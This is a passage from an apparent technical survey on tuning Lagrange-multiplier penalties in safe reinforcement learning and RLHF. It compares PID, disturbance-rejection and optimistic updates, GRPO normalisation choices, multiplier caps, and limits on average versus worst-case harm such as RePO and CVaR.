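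A high K_I removed the oscillations without any extra terms but reduced the reward. At K_I = 0.1, the penalty set by λ jumped between almost zero and overwhelming during the first 500 updates, so the policy had little opportunity to learn the task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ held fairly steady and the reward stayed high.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) compared PID control with a plain Lagrangian method on a robot arm and two navigation tasks, and found no significant difference even after considerable tuning. Average costs during training were slightly lower with PID on all three tasks, at 5.7 against 6.4, 18.2 against 19.2 and 13.7 against 16.7. The paper proposes a competing method, and its comparison used a single pair of gains per task, no derivative term, and navigation tasks with a fixed hazard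 instead of randomly placed ones. The result therefore casts doubt on PID as a general remedy but doesn't contradict the Doggo results.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tested both updates on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25. The table gives the share of training steps with a violation, counted from when a run first reached the limit.

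| Task | Plain multiplier | Proportional and integral terms |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

λ itself moved more smoothly with the proportional term, but on two of the tasks safety didn't improve. The failure on the Goal task may be due to the settings. The integral gain was 0.0001, nominally 350 times smaller than the plain multiplier's step size of 0.035. At that gain, the integral term needs more than 300 updates to raise λ by 1 when the cost stays 30 above the limit. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of gains and conclude that PID control can't be used without tuning.

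### Augmented Lagrangians

An older way to damp oscillation is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², to the objective. The penalty's gradient is cg∇g, so the policy trains as though the multiplier were λ + cg. This effective multiplier rises with the current violation as well as the accumulated violation, as it does with a proportional term.

When K_P equals c, the PID rule and the quadratic penalty apply the same total multiplier, so with small steps and exact measurements they train the policy identically. Stooke and colleagues prefer the PID rule because the quadratic penalty also adds cg∇²g to the friction, and this term can be negative. The PID rule has the same term, but it appears in A, whose curvature term includes the proportional part of the multiplier. In practice the two methods can differ, because the PID rule computes λ once per round of data and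 holds it fixed while the policy updates, whereas a quadratic penalty can respond to each policy update.

The same damping may help when a second network sets a separate multiplier for every situation the system might face. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines damping with a multiplier network of this kind. The experiments on learning rates below show that multiplier networks are especially prone to instability.

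### Disturbance-rejection control

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID gains tuned for one task rarely suit another. Their controller treats everything other than λ that changes the cost, including the policy's own learning and measurement noise, as a single unknown disturbance. It estimates the disturbance from recent costs and adjusts λ to cancel it.

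It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that moves smoothly from the initial cost to the real limit. Suppose the cost starts at 65 and isn't changing, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1. The target is 54 after 10 updates, 33 after 30 and 27 after 50. This avoids the sudden jump in λ that leads to overshoot. But if a policy starts out harmful, the moving target tolerates costs above the real limit at first.

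When expanded, the update is a PID rule around the moving target, whose gains all depend on how quickly the controller revises its estimate. The algorithm sets that speed from the observed costs, so the developer has less to tune. Zhang and colleagues prove that the controller estimates disturbances more accurately than pure integral control, and with less delay if it revises its estimate quickly enough. The proof assumes a simplified model of how the cost responds to λ and bounds on how quickly the disturbance changes, and nobody can check either assumption in advance for a large network.

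The reported reduction in violations of up to 74% matches the best of three settings in a test with a simulated racing car, where the share of training with a violation fell from 79.25% under PID control to 20.43%. In the worst setting, the share was still 69.98%. In the main comparison, which covered four training algorithms and two tasks, the reductions relative to PID control ranged from 3% to 42%. The new controller had the lowest violation rate in all eight cases, but between 29% and 71% of training was still in violation.

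The moving target appears to contribute much of the gain. In the racing-car test with the PPO algorithm, the violation rate was 33% with the complete method, 65% without the moving target and 54% without the adjustable estimation speed. In tests of final policies on a simulated swimmer, violations fell from 28% to 14% with one training algorithm and from 38% to 12% with another, so even the better policies broke the limit about one time in eight.

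### The multiplier's learning rate

Proofs that dual ascent converges usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each value of λ. But a harmful policy can then persist for many updates before the penalty is strong enough to correct it.

Raising the learning rate for λ shortens this delay. In the frictionless example, quadrupling this rate halves both the length of the cycle and the size of the swings in harm. But a measurement error then changes λ by four times as much, which explains why very fast multipliers can disrupt learning.

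*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several safe-learning methods on six tasks, with five random seeds each. A higher learning rate for λ could make performance much worse, particularly when a network set a different multiplier for each situation. The paper advises keeping this rate far below the policy's learning rate. When a four-legged robot had to stay under a speed limit, the ordinary Lagrangian method ended with violations on 27% of steps, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

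This seems to conflict with the Safety Gym result that a faster multiplier reduced violations, but the setups differ in ways that affect how fast λ can safely change. Stooke and colleagues updated λ once per large batch of new experience, using the average measured cost of the batch's episodes. The 2022 comparison used stored experience from older policies and updated λ from a network's estimate of future cost. Errors in that estimate directly affect λ, so a high update rate does more harm.

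The starting value affects the early part of a run in a similar way. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues, λ started at 0.001, and the policy first pursued reward and only later returned to the limit. A policy trained with the best fixed multiplier improved more gradually and cautiously. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a widely used safe reinforcement learning library, warns that a large starting value or learning rate may lead to low reward, while small ones may lead to violations.

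### Average guarantees and the final policy

In the frictionless cycle, harm averages exactly 0.2 over a full cycle, which meets the limit. But half of the checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) are above the limit, and the worst has a harm of 0.3. A developer could achieve the average by keeping every checkpoint and choosing one at random for each request. If they deploy only the last checkpoint, its harm depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

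Theorists measure performance during learning by *regret*, the total shortfall from an ideal policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong regret in counting violations. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.) Weak regret subtracts slack from overruns, so a very cautious policy can cancel out a harmful one, while strong regret counts only the overruns. Over 1,000 updates of the frictionless cycle, weak regret stays near zero, but strong regret reaches about 32, an average overrun of 0.032 per update. A proof of low weak regret therefore does not rule out swings of this kind continuing forever.

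A *last-iterate* guarantee is stronger. It requires the reward of the policy at step k to approach the best feasible reward, and its violations to approach zero, as k grows. The 2024 paper proves this for any number of limits if the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Its method relies on *regularisation*, which adds a small bonus for random behaviour and a small pull of λ towards zero.

Pulling λ toward zero damps the swings, but it also changes the point where training settles. If the frictionless example uses λ̇ = α(x − 0.2 − τλ), where τ is the strength of the pull, the swings fade and λ still settles at 1. But harm settles at 0.2 + τ, slightly above the limit of 0.2, so a τ of 0.01 leaves it at 0.21. The developer can compensate with a lower limit or a smaller τ, but a smaller τ also weakens the damping.

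*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses regularisation and bounds the violation of each limit separately. This is necessary because slack on one limit could otherwise hide an overrun on another.

### Optimistic updates

With larger steps, the frictionless cycle grows. If the policy and λ update at the same time and a cycle takes about 63 updates, the swings grow by 0.5% per update and double in about 139 updates. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives an example of this kind.

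The proposed remedy, called *optimism*, predicts the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will repeat. It replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. In the frictionless example, applying this to both the policy and λ shrinks the swings by 0.5% per update, so they halve in about 137 updates.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the distance to the best policy and multiplier shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. These conditions include Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response some probability. The algorithm must also be able to choose any distribution over responses and compute each update exactly.

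For a neural network, the paper proves only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update, multiplied by a factor that can be as large as 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the distance to the solution that remains after each step. If ρ is 0.99, this factor can reach 200. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a final policy that exceeds the limit, and the update error is hard to measure for a large model.

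In a toy experiment with two possible responses, the policy was allowed to choose the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The reference policy chose it exactly 30% of the time and was the best solution. The ordinary update still failed to converge, while the optimistic update converged to that solution.

The paper also reports a test on a seven-billion-parameter chat model, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. The optimistic version scored better on both helpfulness and safety. But the researchers chose step sizes to destabilise the ordinary method, including 0.5 for λ, compared with the 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds. The result therefore shows that the optimistic version tolerates poor settings, but it doesn't show that it beats a well-tuned multiplier. The final scores also came from learned reward and safety models, so they aren't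 an independent check on harm.

In the chat-model test, the update to λ closely resembles PID control. It uses 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which is the current gradient plus its change since the previous update. Over many updates, the sum of these changes reduces to the last gradient minus the first, which leaves a term proportional to the current violation. The rule is therefore proportional-integral control with equal gains, except that it acts on the logarithm of λ. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains 250 to 1,000 times their moderate integral gain of 0.001, so their rule gives the current violation much more influence relative to the accumulated violation.

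### Which fixes make the final checkpoint safe

The evidence that these fixes shorten unsafe periods comes mostly from experiments, while the argument that the final policy is safe relies mainly on theorems with strong assumptions.

| Fix | Unsafe periods during training | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Faster multiplier | Shorter in Safety Gym, but with less reward | No guarantee |
| Proportional and derivative terms | Shorter in some tests, unchanged in others | Converges if there is enough friction and measurements are exact |
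| Augmented Lagrangian | Same damping in theory as a proportional term | Same condition |
| Disturbance rejection | 3% to 42% fewer violations than PID in the main tests | Safer in tests, but still in violation 12% to 14% of the time |
| Regularised updates | Damping proved, little practical evidence | Converges with exact evaluation, possibly just above the limit |
| Optimistic updates | Steadier at aggressive step sizes | Converges exactly only for an idealised policy |

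Even the convergence results don't guarantee that the policy is within the limit when training stops. A policy that gains reward from harm approaches the limit, so a small error can put it over. Training to a stricter limit provides some margin. In the frictionless example, where harm rises 0.1 above the limit, a training limit of 0.1 would keep the peaks at 0.2.

Spoor and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of deploying the best checkpoint from the run instead of the last one. This works with any of the updates, but the developer must measure the chosen checkpoint's cost again on fresh data, because it may have passed by luck. Suppose the true cost of all 50 checkpoints in a run exceeds the limit by twice the typical measurement error. Each checkpoint would have only a 2.3% chance of passing, but if the errors are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one would pass.

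## How scaling, normalisation and caps change a coefficient's effect

Even a well-tuned λ affects the policy only indirectly. The training code multiplies λ by the cost, combines the result with the reward, rescales the total and often caps λ itself. Any of these steps can reduce the safety term's effective weight while λ stays flat or rises.

### Normalisation within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing the difference by the standard deviation σ of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

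The simplest way to add a safety penalty is to mix the scores first and then normalise the total. With a weight w on the reward, the total is S = wR − λC and the advantage is

A = (S − S̄)/σ(S),

where S̄ is the group's average. To see how much each part contributes, let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and the cost after the same treatment, each with its own average subtracted and divided by its own spread. Then

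A = [wσ(R)/σ(S)] Z_R − [λσ(C)/σ(S)] Z_C.

The bracketed terms are the effective weights, which *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) derives for any number of constraints. The safety term's effective weight is λ·σ(cost)/σ(total), so it depends on how much the cost varies as well as on λ.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, the reward has a spread of 1, and 1% of responses break a safety rule, regardless of their reward. The cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its spread is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. The total has a spread of about 0.5, so the effective weights are about 1 for the reward and 0.1 for safety.

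| Responses with a violation | Spread of the cost | Reward's effective weight relative to safety's | Groups of eight with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.3 to 1 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 32 to 1 | 99% |

Both weights are 0.5 in every row. As training makes violations rarer, the safety term loses influence even if λ doesn't change. It regains that influence if violations return.

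Whether this counts as a distortion is disputed. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the division changes the size of the update but preserves the relative weights of the scores. A violation still offsets exactly one point of reward, as the developer specified, and the ten-to-one ratio arises because violations are rare.

This defence holds within a single group, but each group has its own divisor. Suppose a tuner has raised λ to 0.99 and cut the reward's weight to 0.01. In a group with no violations, only the reward varies, so the total's spread is 0.01 × σ(R). Dividing by that spread cancels the 0.01, and the reward trains the policy at full strength. Similarly, in a group where every response earns the same reward, even a tiny penalty acts at full strength.

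### Normalising each score separately

The usual remedy is to normalise the reward and the cost separately before mixing them, which gives an advantage of wZ_R − λZ_C. The logged weights then apply directly to the normalised scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales rewards by their variance in this way so that they all contribute evenly. It outperformed GRPO on simple choice problems, translation and instruction following.

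*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to normalise separately. Suppose a response can earn one point for each of two goals, and a group has two responses. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response that meets both goals gets no more credit than one that meets only one. Separate normalisation doubles the advantages in the second case. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, separate normalisation raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7% and accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. When they instead left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

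They also found that changing the weights had little effect when one goal was much easier than the other. In mathematics training, they lowered the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong answers on a hard competition benchmark changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either kind of normalisation. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. If a task reward is much easier to earn than the safety reward, a modest increase in the safety weight may also have little effect. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better. With separate normalisation, this raised accuracy on the benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers increased from 0.2% to 12.3%.

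Normalising reward and cost separately also distorts the balance between them. In the worked example, dividing the cost by its spread of 0.1 makes each violation count ten times as much. In the original units, the equal weights become 9% for reward and 91% for safety, and this split changes with the spreads. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed prove in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) that the intended balance is kept only if the spreads are equal or one objective has all the weight.

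One test compared both orders on a simulated hybrid truck that had to finish each trip with its battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. The controller also traded off six costs, including fuel use and battery wear. With separate normalisation, the final charge was up to 0.3 points above the permitted band, and changing the weights had little effect on the truck's behaviour. This is evidence for mixing before normalising when the costs already share a common scale, as they did here, but it comes from a single run of each variant. The distortion from separate normalisation matters less with a Lagrange multiplier than with fixed weights, because the tuner keeps adjusting λ until the measured cost meets the limit.

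Neither order creates a safety signal in a group whose responses all have the same cost. Subtracting the average cost leaves zero for every response, so the policy learns only from the reward. At a violation rate of 1%, the chance that all eight responses in a group are safe is 0.99⁸, or 92%. Even with equal weights and separate normalisation, the root mean square of the reward term over all groups is about 3.6 times that of the safety term. A group would need 69 responses to have a 50% chance of containing a violation.

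The same thing happens when all eight responses are equally harmful. The higher measured cost raises λ, but the policy gets no signal about what to do instead because no response is safer than the others.

Some methods normalise the advantages a second time, over the whole batch. Wang and colleagues show that with a single objective, this step multiplies the signal by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups and M is the number in which scores vary. If scores vary in 8% of groups, the factor is about 3.5. With a reward and a cost, this step divides both by the same number, so it doesn't restore the balance between them.

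A learned cost model causes the opposite problem, because it gives slightly different scores even to eight harmless responses. Dividing by their tiny spread turns these meaningless differences into a full-strength signal. A minimum divisor would limit this. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) uses a minimum that grows with the size of the scores, and also normalises each time step separately. Its constraint applies only at the end of a 3,605-step trip, where scores usually vary least, so a single divisor for the whole trip would weaken the signal where the policy needs it.

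### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues combined GRPO with Lagrange multipliers and compared the two orders of normalisation. Their multipliers pass through a softmax, so all the weights sum to 1. The reward and each constraint have their own free parameter, and a constraint's parameter rises while its violation rate exceeds the limit. A single constraint can dominate the update, but no weight can exceed 1.

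The constraints therefore compete for weight. Suppose the reward and two safety rules each have a third of the weight. If the number that sets the first rule's weight rises by 2, that weight grows to 79% and the second rule's weight drops to 11%, although nothing about the second rule has changed. Girgis and colleagues warn that a constraint the policy can't satisfy could stall progress on all the others.

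The first test was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. The limit was 1% for each kind of violation. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the limits as the multipliers adjusted, and the five runs gave similar results. When the scores were mixed before normalisation, both rates dropped almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent performed worse at its task. With fixed weights, a lava penalty of only 0.01 almost eliminated visits to lava. The algebra above suggests that this happens because, early in training, none of the eight episodes in a group may reach the goal, so the reward doesn't vary and even a tiny penalty acts at full strength.

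In the driving test, the error was in the opposite direction. A three-billion-parameter model planned routes from camera images and had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. When the reward and constraints were mixed before normalisation, the model never met the drivable-area target during training, even though that constraint's multiplier was close to its maximum of 1 and the reward's weight was close to zero. The car's progress along the route, which was part of the reward, kept improving for much of the run. This would be expected if the constraints did not vary within many groups, since the reward would then keep its full strength. With separate normalisation, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as the reward's weight fell.

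The table gives results on difficult recorded scenes. The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation and otherwise increases with progress and comfort.

| Training method | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, mixed first | 64.3% | 88.7% | 0.463 |
| Fixed weights, normalised separately | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.623 |
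| Overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.612 |
| Multipliers, mixed first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 |
| Multipliers with PPO | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.737 |

The fixed weights in the table give 80% of the total weight to staying in the drivable area, yet compliance fell by almost 15 percentage points when the terms were mixed before normalisation. Separate normalisation improved the results with both fixed weights and multipliers, but even the best model missed the 99% target on these scenes. PPO, which uses a second network to estimate future rewards and costs instead of comparing responses within a group, had the fewest collisions but made less progress.

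Training directly on the overall score also made that score worse. A single violation reduces the reward to zero, however good the rest of the drive was. A near miss therefore gets the same reward as a complete failure, and a group in which every attempt contains a violation provides no training signal.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the fixed-weight method of Liu and colleagues cut the average answer to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct. Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation averaged 257 tokens, and 88.7% of its answers were correct. Both methods normalise the scores separately, so the difference comes mainly from replacing fixed weights with a limit, although other fixed weights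 might have narrowed it. The order of normalisation also mattered. When Constrained GRPO mixed the scores before normalising them, answers averaged 120 tokens and only 73.1% were correct. The target for correctness was 95%, which Girgis and colleagues report meeting on the training problems, so some of the shortfall arose on new ones.

### Dividing by 1 + λ and matching gradients

A large λ can change the policy so much in one update that learning becomes unstable. Stooke and colleagues, whose PID controller appeared in the previous section, therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ:

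(R − λC)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)R − uC, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

A λ of 1 gives the cost half the weight, a λ of 2.5 gives it 71%, and a λ of 100 gives it 99%. The ratio of the cost's weight to the reward's is still λ, so the best policy is unchanged. But the penalty's gradient can never be larger than the cost's unscaled gradient, and raising λ beyond about 10 mostly reduces the reward's weight. A policy that is far over the limit may therefore return to it more slowly than a high λ suggests.

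The division doesn't help when the reward changes in size. In the boldness example, doubling the reward doubled the λ needed to hold harm at the limit. Stooke and colleagues handle such changes by multiplying the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇R‖/‖∇C‖,

the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. At λ = 1, the reward and the cost then contribute equally to the update, whatever their units.

One test of this used a simulated point robot with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The best policy is the same in all three cases, but without β the learning curves were very different. At a scale of 10, the controller behaved as though its settings were a tenth of their real values, and λ hadn't reached its final level when training ended. With β, the curves were almost identical at all three scales. Tests in other environments gave similar results.

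Matching the gradients also changes the meaning of λ. In the boldness example, the reward's gradient is 1 and the harm's gradient is 2x, so β is 1/(2x) and the scaled penalty has gradient λ at every x. The policy becomes bolder whenever λ is below 1 and more cautious whenever it is above 1, so λ settles at 1 for any limit that restricts the policy. The reward given up per unit of harm avoided is now λβ, which is 2.5 at the limit of 0.04. A developer who wants to measure this trade-off has to log λβ.

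The rescaling also removes the curvature that damped the swings in this example, so the example becomes as prone to oscillation as the frictionless variant in the previous section. The point-robot tests included a proportional term, which provides damping. β also becomes very large when a batch contains few violations and the cost gradient is close to zero, so it can amplify noise.

### Caps on the multiplier

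Many implementations also cap λ. If the cap is lower than the value needed to enforce the limit, the method becomes a fixed penalty. In the boldness example, a cap of 1 keeps λ below the required 2.5, so harm stays at 0.25 against a limit of 0.04. A plot of λ shows a flat line at the cap, which can be mistaken for strict enforcement.

Caps exist because very large penalties can disrupt learning. In their earlier study of a hybrid vehicle, Rownak and colleagues varied λ, the strength of the penalty for missing the final battery target. In the last fifth of training, 39.8% of trips met the target at λ = 100, 79.7% at λ = 350 and 49.2% at λ = 1,000. They attribute the decline at the highest setting to noisy gradients from the large penalty at the end of each trip. The comparison used a single random seed, but the differences are large.

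Four models were trained with λ capped at 350 and a goal of 99% of trips meeting the target. λ stayed near the cap for most of training, and the average success rate was 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for a standard Lagrangian method. The sweep suggests that a much higher cap would have given worse results.

A cap can also protect usefulness. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that adapt to a new task from a record of their earlier attempts, without changing their parameters. The method multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted cost. λ starts at zero, and dual ascent updates it after every episode.

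To choose the cap, they tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and took the last one before the average final return fell to 75% of its unpenalised level or lower. This gave caps of 1, 10 or 30, depending on the environment. The rule doesn't depend on how large a penalty is needed to meet the limit. In the boldness example, where the unpenalised reward is 1, it would let λ rise only until x fell to 0.75. The cap would then be 0.67 and harm would be 0.56, which is 14 times the limit.

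In the paper's training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the cap probably wasn't the main obstacle. On new tasks, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, though only slightly in one, and 14% to 18% of episodes still went over. In the two navigation environments, the violation rate sometimes rose with a stronger penalty (higher λ), perhaps because ĉ covers only the next step and misses later harm.

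It is a warning sign when the multiplier λ stays at its cap while the cost is above the limit, because the tuner can no longer raise it. A short stay may be harmless. In the work by Ji and colleagues on questions about images, λ stayed at its cap while the model became safer, then fell. If λ doesn't fall, the cap may be too low, the limit may be impossible to meet, or, as the driving test suggests, normalisation may be cancelling the penalty.

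The policy may also lack the information it needs to learn safe behaviour. In the truck study, Rownak and colleagues removed the extra penalties that guided the battery towards its target near the end of a trip. The multipliers rose to their caps, which ranged from 3,800 to 10,000, yet the final charge was up to 12 percentage points below the permitted band. A short run with a higher cap can help separate these causes. If the cost falls, the old cap was too low. If it doesn't, the developer should check how often the cost varies within a group before raising the cap again.

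## Limits on average harm

The tuners described so far nearly always compare the limit with an average cost. Very safe responses can offset harmful ones in that average, so λ can fall while the policy keeps giving harmful answers to the same prompts. This can happen even if the cost model is accurate and λ has its full effect on training.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *safety compensation* for safe responses offsetting harmful ones in an average. In its example, a model answers two prompts. One response has a harm score of −10 and the other +5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half of its responses are harmful.

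### How the prompt mix changes λ

Suppose 90% of the prompts in a batch are harmless and get responses with a harm score of −1, while 10% are dangerous and get responses with a harm score of +5. The average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4. With a limit of zero and a step size of 0.1, dual ascent lowers the penalty weight λ by 0.04 per update. If λ starts at 1, it reaches zero after 25 updates, even though the policy has answered every dangerous prompt harmfully.

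If dangerous prompts make up 20% of the batch, the same behaviour gives an average of +0.2, and λ rises. A developer who adds ordinary questions to the training set to improve helpfulness can therefore make λ fall instead of rise.

Even a rising λ may remove only some of the harm. Suppose a refusal has a cost of −1, while a harmful answer to a dangerous prompt has a cost of 5 but gets 9 more reward. Refusing lowers the cost by 6, so it scores higher overall only when λ is above 9/6 = 1.5. When λ settles at 1.5, the policy refuses just often enough to bring the average cost to zero.

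| Dangerous prompts | Average cost if all get harmful answers | Final λ | Dangerous prompts still answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | +0.2 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 50% | +2.0 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 100% | +5.0 | 1.5 | 17% |

All four policies meet the limit. In the last three rows, one response in six is harmful, because that share makes the average cost zero.

A stricter limit may not make responses to dangerous prompts any safer. In the first batch, the policy can meet a limit of −3 by lowering the cost of its harmless responses from −1 to −4, which brings the average to −3.1. It will do so if extra caution on harmless prompts loses less reward than refusing dangerous ones, because a single λ penalizes every unit of cost equally.

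Using costs that can't be negative prevents this offsetting, but harmless prompts still dilute the average. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1, any other response has a cost of 0, and the limit on the average cost is 0.05. A model that responds harmfully to half of the dangerous prompts meets the limit if dangerous prompts make up 10% of the mix, but exceeds it if they make up 20%.

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of the mix of prompts by training Alpaca-7B, the model that Dai and colleagues started from, on three sets of prompts. Before training, the model's average cost was above the limit on one set, close to it on another and below it on the third. Nearly half of its responses to the third set were unsafe, yet Safe RLHF did not improve safety on that set.

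### Counting only positive costs

Their remedy, RePO (rectified policy optimisation), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). A safe response then counts as zero, however safe it is. Apart from a KL penalty, the objective is the average of

R − λ max(C, 0),

and after each batch the coefficient changes by

λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max),

where α is the step size. The average positive cost is 2.5 in the two-prompt example and 0.5 in the batch with 10% dangerous prompts, so λ rises in both cases. It can never fall, and it stops rising only when every sampled response is safe or λ reaches the cap.

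The algorithm also splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains the policy on reward alone for the safe ones, so the policy gains nothing by making a harmless answer more cautious. For the unsafe ones it uses (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two groups on a similar scale.

Peng and colleagues prove that, with no cap on λ, this problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. A limit of zero harm violates Slater's condition, so λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. Capping λ removes the equivalence. With a cap of 10, for example, a response with a harm score of 0.5 and 9 extra points of reward would still score higher overall than a safe one, because offsetting the extra reward takes a λ of 18.

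The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains on preference pairs for helpfulness and safety in turn. The cost model used in training scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o judged responses to a different set, made up mostly of harmful or misleading requests.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
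|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

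The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows how safe responses can offset unsafe ones in an average. Its average harm score was almost seven points below the limit of zero, but nearly one response in four was unsafe. RePO was safer by both measures without reducing the reward, though some of its responses were still unsafe.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(C, 0) step alone, but other settings differed too. In the Llama runs, RePO used a policy learning rate 2.5 times Safe RLHF's and scaled the reward term down to a twentieth. The paper doesn't list that scaling for Safe RLHF, so part of the gain may come from a weaker reward. The results on the three prompt sets are more specific evidence. At the end of those runs, about a third of each Safe RLHF batch was still unsafe, compared with only a few responses under RePO.

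*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that limits on single responses lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Its own method ignores negative values only after averaging, whereas RePO ignores them before. In the two-prompt example, the average is −2.5, so its penalty is zero, while RePO's average positive cost is 2.5. The objection applies less to RePO than to a search for the worst possible response, because RePO averages the overruns in a batch, so a single extreme response doesn't determine the whole update.

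### The price of a penalty that never falls

RePO's penalty weight, λ, can only rise, so it stays too high after the cost model wrongly flags harmless responses. Suppose a fault makes the cost model score 20% of harmless responses at +5 for 100 updates. With a step size of 0.1, which Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca, λ rises by 10 and doesn't fall after the developer fixes the fault.

Small, persistent errors have a similar effect. If the cost model always scores 5% of harmless responses at +2, λ rises by 0.01 per update and goes from 1 to a cap of 15 in 1,400 updates, even if the policy never does any harm. In a long training run with an imperfect cost model, λ therefore stays at the cap and acts as a fixed penalty.

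A high λ could also cause over-refusal. If the cost model often mistakes accurate answers about medicines for harmful ones, the policy can avoid the penalty by refusing such questions. RePO limits this pressure by applying no penalty to responses whose cost is below zero, and the reward rose slightly in both experiments. But none of the four outside test sets consists of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so over-refusal remains plausible and unmeasured here. A developer could reset λ by hand after confirming a false alarm, so that the reduction would at least be deliberate.

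### Limits on the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. In reinforcement learning, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets a safety limit on this average instead of on the average cost of all outcomes.

In the batch with 10% dangerous prompts, the worst 10% of responses average +5, the worst 20% average +2 and the worst 50% average +0.2. The average reaches zero at 60%, so this policy violates a CVaR limit of zero for any share below that. Safer responses within the chosen share can still offset harmful ones, but the safest responses no longer count.

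CVaR is closely related to RePO's measure. For a share α of the worst responses, it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds ν, of

ν + (average of max(C − ν, 0))/α.

Setting ν to zero shows that CVaR is never more than RePO's average positive cost divided by α. If that average is 0.02 and α is 0.01, the worst 1% of responses have an average cost of at most 2.

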